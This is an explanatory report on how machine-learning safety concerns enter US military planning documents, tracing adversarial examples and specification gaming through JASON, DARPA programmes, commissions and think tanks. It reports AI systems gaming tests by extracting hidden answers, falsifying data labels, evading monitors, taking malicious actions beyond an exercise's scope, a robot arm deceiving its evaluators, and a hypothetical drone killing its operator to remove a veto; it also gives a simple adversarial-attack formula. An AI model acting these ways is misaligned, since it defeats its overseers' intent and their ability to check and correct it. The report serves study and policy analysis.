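# How machine-learning safety concerns enter military planning documents

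## What worries machine-learning researchers, and what counts as a planning document?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which engineers train a system on data instead of writing its rules by hand. Armed forces use such systems to pick out vehicles in radar and drone images, to sort intelligence and, increasingly, to draft options for commanders. Machine-learning safety researchers study how these systems go wrong when conditions change, when an opponent interferes, or when training produces a system that works towards a goal its designers did not want.

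If defence ministries respond to such worries, they do so in documents. In the narrow military sense, a planning document is an operation plan, which sets out how a force will fight a particular campaign. Most operation plans are secret. In the wider sense, a planning document is any document in which a ministry decides what it will build, buy, test or use. The United States has the fullest public record of these. Its Department of Defense, commonly called the Pentagon, has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.

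### Six technical concerns

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the conditions the system meets in use. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) gives the example of a network trained on sunny pictures, which may struggle in rain. Robustness is the ability to keep performing when conditions change like this or when an adversary interferes. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available image detectors, trained on civilian pictures, on 3,316 new frames of soldiers, tanks and other vehicles filmed in France and Norway. The detectors only had to tell people from vehicles. The best came close to 30% average precision, a score that falls with missed objects and false alarms and is 100% for a perfect detector.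 Extra training on civilian drone footage improved results for views from the air but worsened them for views from the ground. The team, drawn from research institutes and defence firms, concluded that training on military images is still crucial.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a learned model misreads it. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested patches, which are patterns that an attacker places in a scene. Against one small vision-language model, the attacks succeeded 57.7% of the time on familiar scenes and 35.4% on driving scenes that the patches were not designed for. On familiar scenes the model nearly always failed by reporting no object, which the rest of a system can detect. Most failures on the driving scenes put the object in the wrong place or picked out a different one, and a downstream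 system cannot detect either error. Language models face a related attack, prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads. Defences against prompt injection have improved fast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on a model released that September, gives resistance to one set of these attacks as 99.79%, up from 96.23%.

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found it in June 2026 while testing GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, on software tasks. METR was measuring the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted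 hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success, which is how a test office that looked only at final scores would have counted it. Excluding the cheating attempts gives 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR regarded none of these figures as robust.

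Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a goal that merely coincided with the intended one in training. In the standard case, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) retells, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent could still navigate the level as well as before, which is why *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) treats such cases as more than failures of capability. Two goals can produce identical behaviour in training and different behaviour outside it. The problem matters more for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, because developers train them in several stages with different objectives, as *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.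 A policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, gives a military example: a planning tool rewarded for advice consistent with existing doctrine may do badly against an enemy who fights irregularly.

Opacity is the difficulty of finding out what a trained system relies on. Engineers can inspect every number inside a neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, and still not know why it gave an answer. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle*, demonstrated this on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles that has been the field's main benchmark for more than 25 years. A modern network identified 99.1% of the vehicles correctly. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and trained the network again from scratch. It still scored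 73.3%, where guessing would score 10%. With images showing little besides the vehicle, the score was 98.5%. Since a network can score well using either the vehicle or the ground around it, researchers cannot tell from the score alone which one it used.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise a test as a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, gave 12 models 746 transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. A model's score is the chance that it ranks a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model scored highest. These scores don't show whether models act on this ability.

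OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra summarises tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, that show why test results can be hard to interpret. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% at the highest effort setting. Apollo, which had only three days for the work, therefore declined to treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way. Counting written remarks also underestimates this awareness. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described evaluation awareness in its Mythos 5 model as "significant, and not always verbalized".

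### Unreliability and misalignment

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the objectives its designers or operators intend. A misaligned system pursues a different objective, perhaps very well, whereas an unreliable one pursues the right objective but often fails to achieve it. Distribution shift and adversarial examples mostly cause unreliability, while specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation are forms of misalignment. Opacity and evaluation awareness make both problems harder to detect.

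The difference matters to a buyer because the obvious remedy, a more capable model, fixes only one of the two problems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine a targeting aid that has learned to favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. Better sensors and faster reasoning would help that system find more of the wrong targets. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper for national-security readers, also makes this argument.

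Even plain unreliability is slow to fix. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, deliberately broke some of the software tools and asked the models how sure they were. Over those 24 months, accuracy rose a good deal but reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on structured customer-service tasks and barely any on open-ended research tasks. Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its actual rate of success, clearly improved, which is relevant to the military example below. Smaller models were often as consistent from run to run as larger ones, or more so. Image detectors show a similar pattern. In *SULAND v2* (2026), a benchmark for spotting landmines on the surface, larger versions of a detector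 did not always keep more of their accuracy when the surroundings changed.

It is less clear whether misalignment gets worse as models become more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that more capable systems could pursue misaligned goals more effectively and deceive the people overseeing them. The evidence from recent models is mixed. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra was better at evading its monitors when told to try.

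The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra hard cybersecurity exercises in a simulation. In 60 of 499 runs, it took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise, such as slipping harmful code into other people's software. The instructions for those runs didn't mention internet use. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents. On this evidence, a more capable model is not necessarily worse aligned than the last one. But a wrong objective can do more damage in a more capable model and is harder to notice.

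### The Air Force test of 2021

The best-known military example concerns unreliability. In December 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a recent test of an experimental target-recognition program. Defense One published the original account, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, and Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) relayed it on 13 December. The program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in sensor data gathered at an angle, and it did well in perfect conditions. The testers then had it look for several missiles in data that another sensor had gathered from almost directly overhead.

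The program's stated confidence on the changed task was 90%, but Simpson estimated that it was right about 25% of the time. An analyst who trusted that confidence would expect about 10 errors in 100 identifications and get about 75. Rabanser and colleagues measure calibration by sorting answers into groups by stated confidence, finding the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and subtracting the weighted average of those differences from 1. A perfect score is 1. If the program's average confidence was 90%, its score was at most 1 − (0.90 − 0.25) = 0.35.

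Simpson found the false confidence more worrying than the low accuracy. He blamed the training data and saw no reason for the Air Force to give up on AI for detecting targets. Defense One explained that the data is hard to fix because pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle are scarce, whereas a maker of driverless cars can photograph more pedestrians.

The example needs some care because it is a general's spoken summary of one test, with no published data. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so outsiders can't tell which change caused the poor result. The 90% in the headline is the program's confidence, not a measured success rate. A 2026 article in Military Times blurred the story further by giving the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", although Simpson was describing an experiment.

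In a November 2026 measurement, Shaya isolated the effect of viewing angle using a newer radar collection that covers 40 types of civilian vehicle at four downward viewing angles. Every run used the same number of training images, 230 per type, so any difference in the results came from the angles and not from the amount of data. Networks trained on a single angle scored 83–89% at that angle. Average accuracy was 57% at 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. Changing the surroundings did even more harm, with accuracy falling from 96.8% on the training scenes to 22.8% on new ones.

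Shaya also tested what is probably the normal situation in an intelligence library, where most vehicles have images from the right angle and a few do not. At a 45-degree gap, the network correctly identified the vehicles without such images 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no vehicle had them. It labeled 89.5% of the images of these vehicles as a vehicle it had been trained on from that angle, while random guessing would have done so 75% of the time.

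The 26% and Simpson's 25% come from different tasks, so their closeness is a coincidence and cannot show a trend. Shaya's work is also a limited guide to military systems because it used civilian vehicles and a small set of images, and armed forces may hold far more. But it does show that the weakness Simpson described persists in a modern network under controlled conditions. A second network, pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, performed no better in new surroundings. Shaya's proposed safeguard does not require a better network. Radar operators know the angle of every image they take, so software can calculate how far that angle is from the nearest reference image's and send the case to a human analyst when the gap is large.

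### Kinds of document

A safeguard like that can enter several kinds of ministry document, and its force depends on which kind. The table lists these documents roughly from weakest to strongest, with examples from American offices.

| Kind of document | Who issues it | What follows if someone ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | The president, the Secretary of Defense or the head of a service | No penalty, though a project that ignores it may lose out when leaders divide the budget |
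| Statement of principles | Usually the Secretary | No penalty; critics and legislators can hold the text up against the conduct |
| Guidance or toolkit | A staff office, such as that of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), which oversees the Pentagon's AI policy | Nothing, unless a binding document makes its use compulsory |
| Memorandum | The president, the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary | Superiors can overrule or discipline subordinates; a successor can cancel the memorandum |
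| Directive or instruction | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary for directives, senior officials below them for instructions | Officials can refuse to approve a project and can discipline staff; the Pentagon can also waive or rewrite its own rule |
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | The Pentagon breaks the law; Congress can withhold money and summon officials, though courts seldom step in |
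| Contract clause | A government contracting officer and a company | The injured party can seek a remedy, such as withheld payment, termination or damages |

The most important distinction inside the Pentagon is between guidance and issuances, the formal name for its standing internal rules. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5025.01* (2014) made issuances the means of codifying policy and listed five types: directives, instructions, manuals, directive-type memorandums and administrative instructions. (The current version, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), took effect on 20 January 2026.) An issuance must pass a legal review, and under the Department of Defense's *5025 01 Change Summary*, one that fails is reworked and reviewed again. Guides are outside this system. When staff asked for a standard template for them, the Department of Defense replied that its issuances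 programme supports only the formal types. A project manager may ignore even an excellent toolkit on AI safety.

Memorandums are the hardest to rank because one from the president or the Secretary is an order that can bind thousands of people from the day it is signed, while one from a staff office may be only advice. Contract clauses are also awkward to rank, since they cannot override a statute and bind only the parties who signed. They come last in the table because they reach the company that builds the system and each side has a financial reason to enforce them.

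Even a high-ranking document may not cover every relevant system. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapon systems, does not cover the decision-support tools that recommend targets to commanders.

### Four levels of uptake

A document's strength does not determine how much it changes what engineers do. No official scale measures this uptake, so later sections compare documents on a four-level scale made for this report.

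1. *Stated in a document.* An official text names the concern. A sentence in a strategy is enough.
2. *Required by a rule.* A binding text gives an identifiable person or office a duty to do something about it.
3. *Funded and staffed.* Money and people exist for the work.
4. *Checked in practice.* Someone has tested a real system against the requirement or audited a project, and the result could count against it.

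A concern does not have to move up these levels in order. For example, the Air Force checked a real program under changed conditions in 2021, and Simpson mentioned no rule requiring it to.

Section 1533 of the annual defence act for fiscal year 2026 responds to the concern that the Pentagon lacks a standard way to assess the AI models it uses. It gives a cross-functional team, drawn from several parts of the Pentagon, the job of developing a standardised assessment framework. The provision therefore states the concern and, because it is law, requires a response. The evidence on money and people is partial. The act provides for a team, but in 2026 Rosen and Anderson-Samways were still urging the Pentagon to fund more testing for the period before the framework is ready. They described the framework as not yet developed, so no model could have been assessed against it at that point. The provision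 had reached the second level, with part of the third in place.

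## How do researchers' concerns reach defence planners?

Few of these concerns began inside a defence ministry. They reached the Pentagon through scientific advisers, commissions, studies funded by a military service, research agencies and, more recently, think tanks and organisations that test AI models. A citation, a witness list, a shared author or a programme document that quotes the programme's orders is good evidence that earlier advice influenced a policy. Similar wording is poor evidence, because a policy can resemble earlier advice without being based on it.

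### Scientific advisers

JASON is a group of independent scientists, mostly academics, that has advised the US government since 1960. The Pentagon's research and engineering office sponsored JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). In January 2015, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and other prominent figures had signed an open letter on the benefits and dangers of AI. In its written instructions for the study, the office cited that letter and took up a researchers' concern by asking whether anyone could verify AI agents well enough to ensure that they "do what we want them to do".

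JASON replied that verification of AI agents was immature. Seventeen people had briefed the group over three days in June and July 2016, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who had argued publicly that machines with badly chosen objectives could be dangerous, and Peter Norvig of Google, whose slides supplied two of the report's figures.

JASON's main warning was that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, was weak on all of what it called the "ilities": reliability, maintainability, accountability, verifiability, "attackability" and similar qualities that engineers expect of a finished product. JASON thought the weakness might be intrinsic. The training process sets millions or billions of numbers inside a network, and their values depend on the data, its order and the training method. Two networks trained differently for the same job will probably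 give different outputs for rare inputs, and nobody can work out in advance how either will respond to every possible input.

JASON therefore recommended that the Pentagon support a discipline of AI engineering, with particular attention to the "ilities". It also advised that requirements include error rates, and that testers look for weaknesses outside the expected conditions, since training data may not represent the real world and some errors are much worse than others. The Air Force test that Simpson described in 2021 was of this kind, but the similarity is not evidence that the testers had read JASON's report.

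The group was much less receptive to worries about what goals advanced systems might pursue. JASON wrote that, to most computer scientists, claims of an existential threat "seem at best uninformed". It associated goals and intent with artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with broad human-like abilities, and advised the Pentagon to keep its research in that area modest. This was a reasonable reading of the field in 2016, but it treated pursuit of the wrong objective as a problem for a distant general intelligence, when quite simple systems can also have this problem. In its section on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying to raise a score, JASON describes a program that taught itself Atari games but does not warn that a system might raise the score in a way its designers did not want.

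### Commissions and commissioned studies

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the defence act for fiscal year 2019. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, was vice-chair. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that opponents could deceive AI systems by manipulating their inputs or training data, and that protection against such attacks had mostly been an afterthought. It called for dedicated red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also wanted the Pentagon to test AI continuously, including after fielding.

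Eric Horvitz, an AI researcher and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was one of the 15 commissioners. In 2015 he had published an article on the risks of AI with Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher who briefed JASON the following year. One of these risks was the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem, in which a machine carries out an instruction literally and produces a result its owner never wanted. Horvitz knew this concern well and helped write the commission's advice, but his membership doesn't show who wrote which sentences.

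A commission can also influence official documents unusually directly. This one published draft legislation with its recommendations, and Congress included a number of its proposals in annual defence acts.

A commissioned study answers narrower questions, which its sponsor chooses. For the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), the Air Force asked the committee to compare the service's testing methods with those of industry, consider examples of "AI corruption" in operations and under cyberattack, and recommend research that might help to detect and reduce such corruption. The last two tasks concerned interference with a working system. None of the three covered what happens when a system learns the wrong objective, and the committee excluded artificial general intelligence from the study.

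The National Academies committee warned that seventy years of flight testing experience does not carry over directly to software that learns from data and gives probabilistic answers. It sorted military AI into three groups by how hard each is to test. The easiest is a single element inside a larger system, such as a route planner. The method still matters in this group, because testers can prove a route-planning algorithm correct, while a neural network that detects targets has different weaknesses. Independent systems, which combine several elements and give people results through a fixed interface, are harder to test. The hardest are systems in which a person and a machine share a task and pass control back and forth, because small mismatches between the two are difficult to anticipate or simulate. The committee added that a chatbot interface may lead users to expect this sort of teamwork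 from a system that cannot provide it.

The National Academies committee urged testers to write policies and procedures specific to AI as soon as possible. Air Force test leaders had told the committee that, except possibly in classified programmes, the service had not yet bought any modern AI through its standard process for major programmes, so the advice was well timed. Of 80 Air Force projects with AI in April 2021, 74 were funded with research money and only six with procurement money. The study's origin is well documented because the Air Force asked for it, but its later influence is harder to establish because several other bodies were calling for AI-specific testing in the same years.

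### Adversarial examples: from a panda to military exercises

The concern with the clearest path through these routes is the adversarial example. Christian Szegedy of Google and colleagues from several institutions described the effect in image networks in December 2013. A year later Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy published "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", which gave a quick way of producing such images:

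altered image = original image + ε × sign(gradient)

The gradient shows, for every number in the image, whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error. The attacker needs only this direction, and ε sets the size of the step. A tiny step is enough because an image contains so many numbers. In the simplest case, a model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the average size of a weight is m, shifting every input by ε in the harmful direction changes the total by ε × m × n. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels in three colours contains 3 million numbers. If m is 0.001, shifting each number by 0.007 changes the total by 21.

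This paper's path to an official adviser is fully documented, because JASON cited it and reproduced its best-known example. A network identified a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers added the calculated pattern at a strength of 0.007, the picture looked the same to a person, but the network called it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. JASON concluded that networks of this kind will always have pockets of misclassified images. Some commercial users might tolerate such mistakes, but the Pentagon probably could not.

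Two years later DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for early-stage research, began funding work on the problem. Its announcement of the GARD programme (DARPA, 2019) gave the example of a visibly altered stop sign that a driver would still recognise but a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit. The call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), describes an arms race that the defenders were losing. The most promising defence was adversarial training, in which engineers search for the small alteration of each training image that most misleads the network, then teach the network to withstand it. The method was slow and protected only against the kind of alteration the engineers had chosen in advance.

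DARPA wanted defences against whole classes of attack. The 48-month plan covered attacks that poisoned training data and attacks that altered inputs, whether through physical changes such as stickers or changes to digital files. It included attackers who knew everything about a network and others who knew almost nothing. DARPA also barred organisations selected to build defences from running the evaluation, so that none would assess its own work.

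The evidence that GARD resulted from JASON's advice is weak. The introduction to DARPA's call credits a fast-growing research field and does not mention JASON. The head of the DARPA office that later ran GARD had briefed JASON in June 2016, so DARPA may have influenced JASON instead. Most likely both drew on the same research.

DARPA's *GARD* programme page lists public results including a virtual testbed called Armory, a toolbox for attacking and defending models, and a set of images for studying physical patches. In March 2024 Matt Turek, a deputy director of the office that ran GARD, said that DARPA had given some of the tools to the CDAO. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), his example of the danger was a sticker that might make software mistake a tank for a school bus. The Pentagon requested $10 million for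 GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending. Such a handover gives an office the means to test its systems but does not oblige any project to use them.

The best evidence that this was not enough came from DARPA itself. DARPA's *Future Program* (2025), the January notice for a successor called SABER, stated that no known body of people and tools existed for checking fielded military AI against such attacks, so the operational risk was unknown. The notice's first reference is the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, which JASON had cited eight years earlier. The other references are three more research papers and a government contract listing. The 2021 commission had also called for AI red teams, but the notice does not cite it, so the similarity does not show that the commission influenced SABER.

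DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), moves the work from the laboratory to the field. It points out that most published attacks assume full access to the network and perfect control of its input. An enemy would have to get that access first, and a printed patch outdoors has to work in glare, in bad weather and from changing angles. Published success rates are therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. This is a fair objection to much of the academic literature and to quoting laboratory figures as a measure of battlefield risk.

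DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month programme with two nine-month exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow down an autonomous ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it tries to make drones with rotors fail at missions such as reconnaissance or strike. The team receives no passwords or model files beforehand, and may combine physical tricks, hacking and electronic warfare as long as it attacks the AI components. Each exercise begins with a baseline experiment using existing tools, and the team repeats the attempt in months three, six and nine. Proposals were due in May 2025, so the programme should run into 2027.

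SABER mainly covers systems that classify or detect things. The DARPA call excludes generative AI, including the language models that the Pentagon has since been rushing to adopt. Work on those models comes under a different programme.

### The AI Action Plan and AI Forge

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Among many measures to speed up AI development, it recommended that DARPA lead a programme to advance interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. Interpretability research addresses opacity by trying to work out why a model behaves as it does. DARPA was to work with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing advanced AI.

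The resulting programme is the clearest documented link. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university teams that want to take part, quotes the recommendation in a footnote with its page number and builds the programme around the same three topics. DARPA also names as sources a January 2026 workshop, which brought together eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, and its discussions with the people who wrote the plan. NSF said that a nonprofit would run the programme's forum, starting in summer 2026.

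The guide uses researchers' vocabulary with few changes. DARPA explains that many AI failures are "failures of intent" rather than ordinary software bugs. It attributes them to goal misspecification, in which the training objective does not capture what people wanted, and to goal misgeneralisation. DARPA also warns that agents with evaluation awareness can game their tests. It wants agents to run in sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach, and it wants sandbox designers to assume that the agent inside may not be trustworthy.

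The term "AI control" has changed meaning between researchers and defence planners. Researchers generally use it for measures meant to keep people safe even if a model is misaligned. DARPA defines it as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", which is close to what researchers call alignment, and its list of control problems covers both alignment and control in the researchers' sense. A university team that knows only the narrower meaning could overlook the alignment work DARPA is asking for.

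AI Forge is a research programme, and the guide sets no requirements for military projects. But the programme does give researchers further chances to contribute. DARPA promised to revise the list of problems every six months, and the programme's website, hosted by GovSignals, already shows a second list with a fourth topic, AI assurance. That topic includes how to justify continued trust in a system for a particular mission as conditions change. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a call for universities to describe what they could contribute, appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish.

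Some of DARPA's other current work resembles older advice but has no visible link to it. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* describes a programme that combines statistical prediction with rule-based reasoning, for uses such as planning a course of action. In 2017, JASON suggested that neural networks would be safer in hybrid systems where other components supervise them. The idea is common enough that DARPA could have taken it from many other sources.

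### Think tanks and evaluators

In the newest route, organisations that study misalignment in current models address the Pentagon directly. In its Action Plan, the White House had told the Pentagon, the intelligence director's office and two civilian standards bodies to refine their frameworks for AI assurance, the process of gathering evidence that a system is fit for use. Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), a memorandum published that October, offered text for the new guidance.

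Apollo Research warned about scheming, in which a model pursues a misaligned goal while hiding its abilities or intentions. It argued that a scheming model is neither reliable nor governable, since it does not behave as intended and may resist correction. Reliability and governability were already among the principles that the Pentagon took from its Defense Innovation Board in 2020, so officials could accept the argument without adopting a new principle.

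Apollo Research then recommended testing whether models do things such as disable oversight, deliberately underperform, copy themselves elsewhere, lie about their actions or game a reward. Because a clean result does not prove that a model is safe, it said agencies should also run control evaluations, which check whether safeguards would contain a scheming model that the first tests had missed. Testing should begin in controlled settings, then move to realistic ones that at first involve low stakes and unclassified information. Agencies should write down beforehand what results they would accept. Until new guidance arrived, they could put acceptable failure rates into prototype agreements, using the Pentagon's authority to make deals outside normal procurement rules.

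The last proposal is the most practical, because a contract can bind a developer without a new policy. Apollo carries out scheming evaluations itself, so it was recommending more of its own kind of work. This does not make the advice wrong, but it gives officials good reason to seek a second opinion on how much testing is enough.

*Off Target*, which CNAS published in March 2026, argues that misalignment should be treated separately from unreliability when AI is bought, tested and fielded. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can sometimes catch a model planning to deceive someone. CNAS warns that if the government penalises developers during procurement whenever such reasoning appears, they may train models to stop writing it down, which could remove the evidence but leave the behaviour. CNAS also suspects that misalignment is more likely to surface in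 military use, because war produces situations unlike those in training and enemies try to disrupt the system.

Besides research, the paper recommends that the government have staff with specific expertise in alignment, and that it use test environments realistic enough that a model cannot easily recognise them. Red teams should act as a misaligned model would and look for ways past the safeguards. Agencies with sensitive uses should consider buying from at least two independent developers, so that a hidden fault in one model does not affect everything and one model can help to check another. CNAS tied several of these proposals to the 2026 defence authorisation act. The act preceded the paper, so the paper cannot have inspired it and instead advises on how to carry it out.

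The safety community and former defence officials are clearly talking to each other, and the CNAS paper shows some of their personal connections. CNAS thanks Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, for comments on the paper. It also thanks Matteo Pistillo, who works on policy at Apollo, and cites an article by Pistillo on the difference between misalignment and unreliability. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety research, supported the paper.

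The public documents do not establish that serving officials drew on either paper for AI Forge. CNAS asked DARPA and NSF to fund alignment research that companies neglect, and three months later DARPA published a guide to research that it says companies neglect. But the Action Plan had ordered the programme in July 2025, before either paper appeared, and the workshop that settled its research problems took place two months before *Off Target*. DARPA does not name Apollo or CNAS among its sources, though they may have influenced the programme through conversations that left no record.

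### Specification gaming and the drone story

Concerns about specification gaming reached defence planners by a less orderly route. On 21 June 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They wanted to replace talk of distant superintelligence with problems that engineers could already study, and one of the five they chose was reward hacking. In their running example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can earn that reward by switching off its camera.

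The warning was well timed for military readers, since JASON's briefings began six days later. But JASON's section on reinforcement learning, where the warning would have fitted, does not mention it. The JASON report does cite a 2014 paper by Google engineers on the hidden maintenance costs of machine learning, which was closer to JASON's interest in the "ilities".

The concern became famous in military circles through a story that Col. Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. In the story, a drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator had to approve each strike. When the operator refused, the drone killed the operator, who was keeping it from earning points. After its trainers deducted points for that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's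 orders.

The society's published summary described this as a simulated test, and news organisations around the world repeated it. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. On 2 June the society added a correction in which Hamilton admitted he had misspoken. The story was a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," Hamilton said, but he added that the outcome was plausible.

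The story's reasoning holds under its own assumptions. Suppose that a destroyed site is worth v points and that the operator approves a strike with probability p. A drone that obeys scores p × v on average. A drone that first removes the operator's veto scores v − c, where c is the penalty for removing it. Removing the veto scores higher whenever c is smaller than (1 − p) × v. If a site is worth 10 points and the operator approves 70% of strikes, any penalty below 3 points is too low. A heavy penalty for killing the operator discourages only that method. Destroying the communication tower still carries no penalty, so trainers who ban one shortcut at a time will always leave others open.

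The scenario relies on weak assumptions. The drone would need to know where its orders came from, have permission to fire at its own side, and have discovered during training that doing so raised its score. An engineer could also remove the incentive by awarding points only for strikes that the operator had approved, but the system could then gain by misleading the operator. CNAS describes a real experiment in which this kind of deception happened. Researchers trained a robotic arm to grasp objects, using the judgement of people who watched through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to have grasped it.

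The robotic arm and the cheating that METR measured in GPT-5.6 Sol are both better evidence for the concern than the drone. Hamilton's version had the advantage of being about a weapon, but its correction gave sceptics a reason to dismiss the whole subject. The story is also a poor link between research and planning, because Hamilton said only that the idea came from outside the military and didn't name "Concrete Problems" as its source. A conference talk isn't an official document, so the story did not reach even the first level of the four-level scale.

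### How far the two concerns got

The table shows the public record of each concern in order.

| Step | Adversarial examples | Specification gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | Goodfellow and colleagues, December 2014 | "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", June 2016 |
| Advice to the Pentagon | JASON, 2017, citing the paper | Apollo Research, 2025, and CNAS, 2026 |
| Official research programme | GARD, 2019 | AI Forge, 2026, under the name goal misspecification |
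| Tools handed to a Pentagon office | Some GARD tools went to the CDAO by March 2024 | No documented case |
| Trials on military systems | SABER, planned in 2025 | No documented case; AI Forge is looking for methods |

Adversarial examples took a little over four years to get from the paper that JASON and DARPA both cite to a funded programme, while specification gaming took ten years. Work on adversarial examples is now funded and staffed, which puts the concern firmly at the third level. It will reach the fourth if SABER's exercises go ahead as designed, because a red team that stops a vehicle or a drone produces a result that counts against the system. Through AI Forge, specification gaming has reached the first level and partly the third, since the programme exists but the problem is only one item in one of its topics.

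Neither concern reached the second level by these routes. DARPA's calls impose duties on the researchers it funds, and the advisers had no power to bind anyone.

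## What becomes of a technical concern when it is written as a principle?

The Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee that advises the Pentagon's leaders, could only make recommendations, like the other advisers. But the Pentagon adopted its five AI principles less than four months after the board proposed them, then produced a memorandum, a plan with 64 tasks and several toolkits to carry them out. This continuous series of documents shows how researchers' warnings change as they become instructions for a project manager. Two of the five principles, "reliable" and "governable", contain most of the machine-learning safety content.

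Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, traces the board's guidelines to a request from the Defense Secretary in 2018, the same year Google employees protested against their company's work on software for analysing military drone footage. Over 15 months the board, under Eric Schmidt, consulted more than 100 experts, held two public listening sessions and collected almost 200 pages of public comments. It also tested its draft in a classified session, using intelligence on how AI might appear in war. A board member said in CSET's *Ethical AI Standards for DoD Unveiled at Georgetown* that some of the people the board heard from believed no use of AI was ethical.

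The Defense Innovation Board released its AI principles on 31 October 2019 in two documents. *AI Principles* is a short paper containing the five principles and twelve recommendations, and a much longer supporting document gives the technical reasons.

### The board's technical reasons

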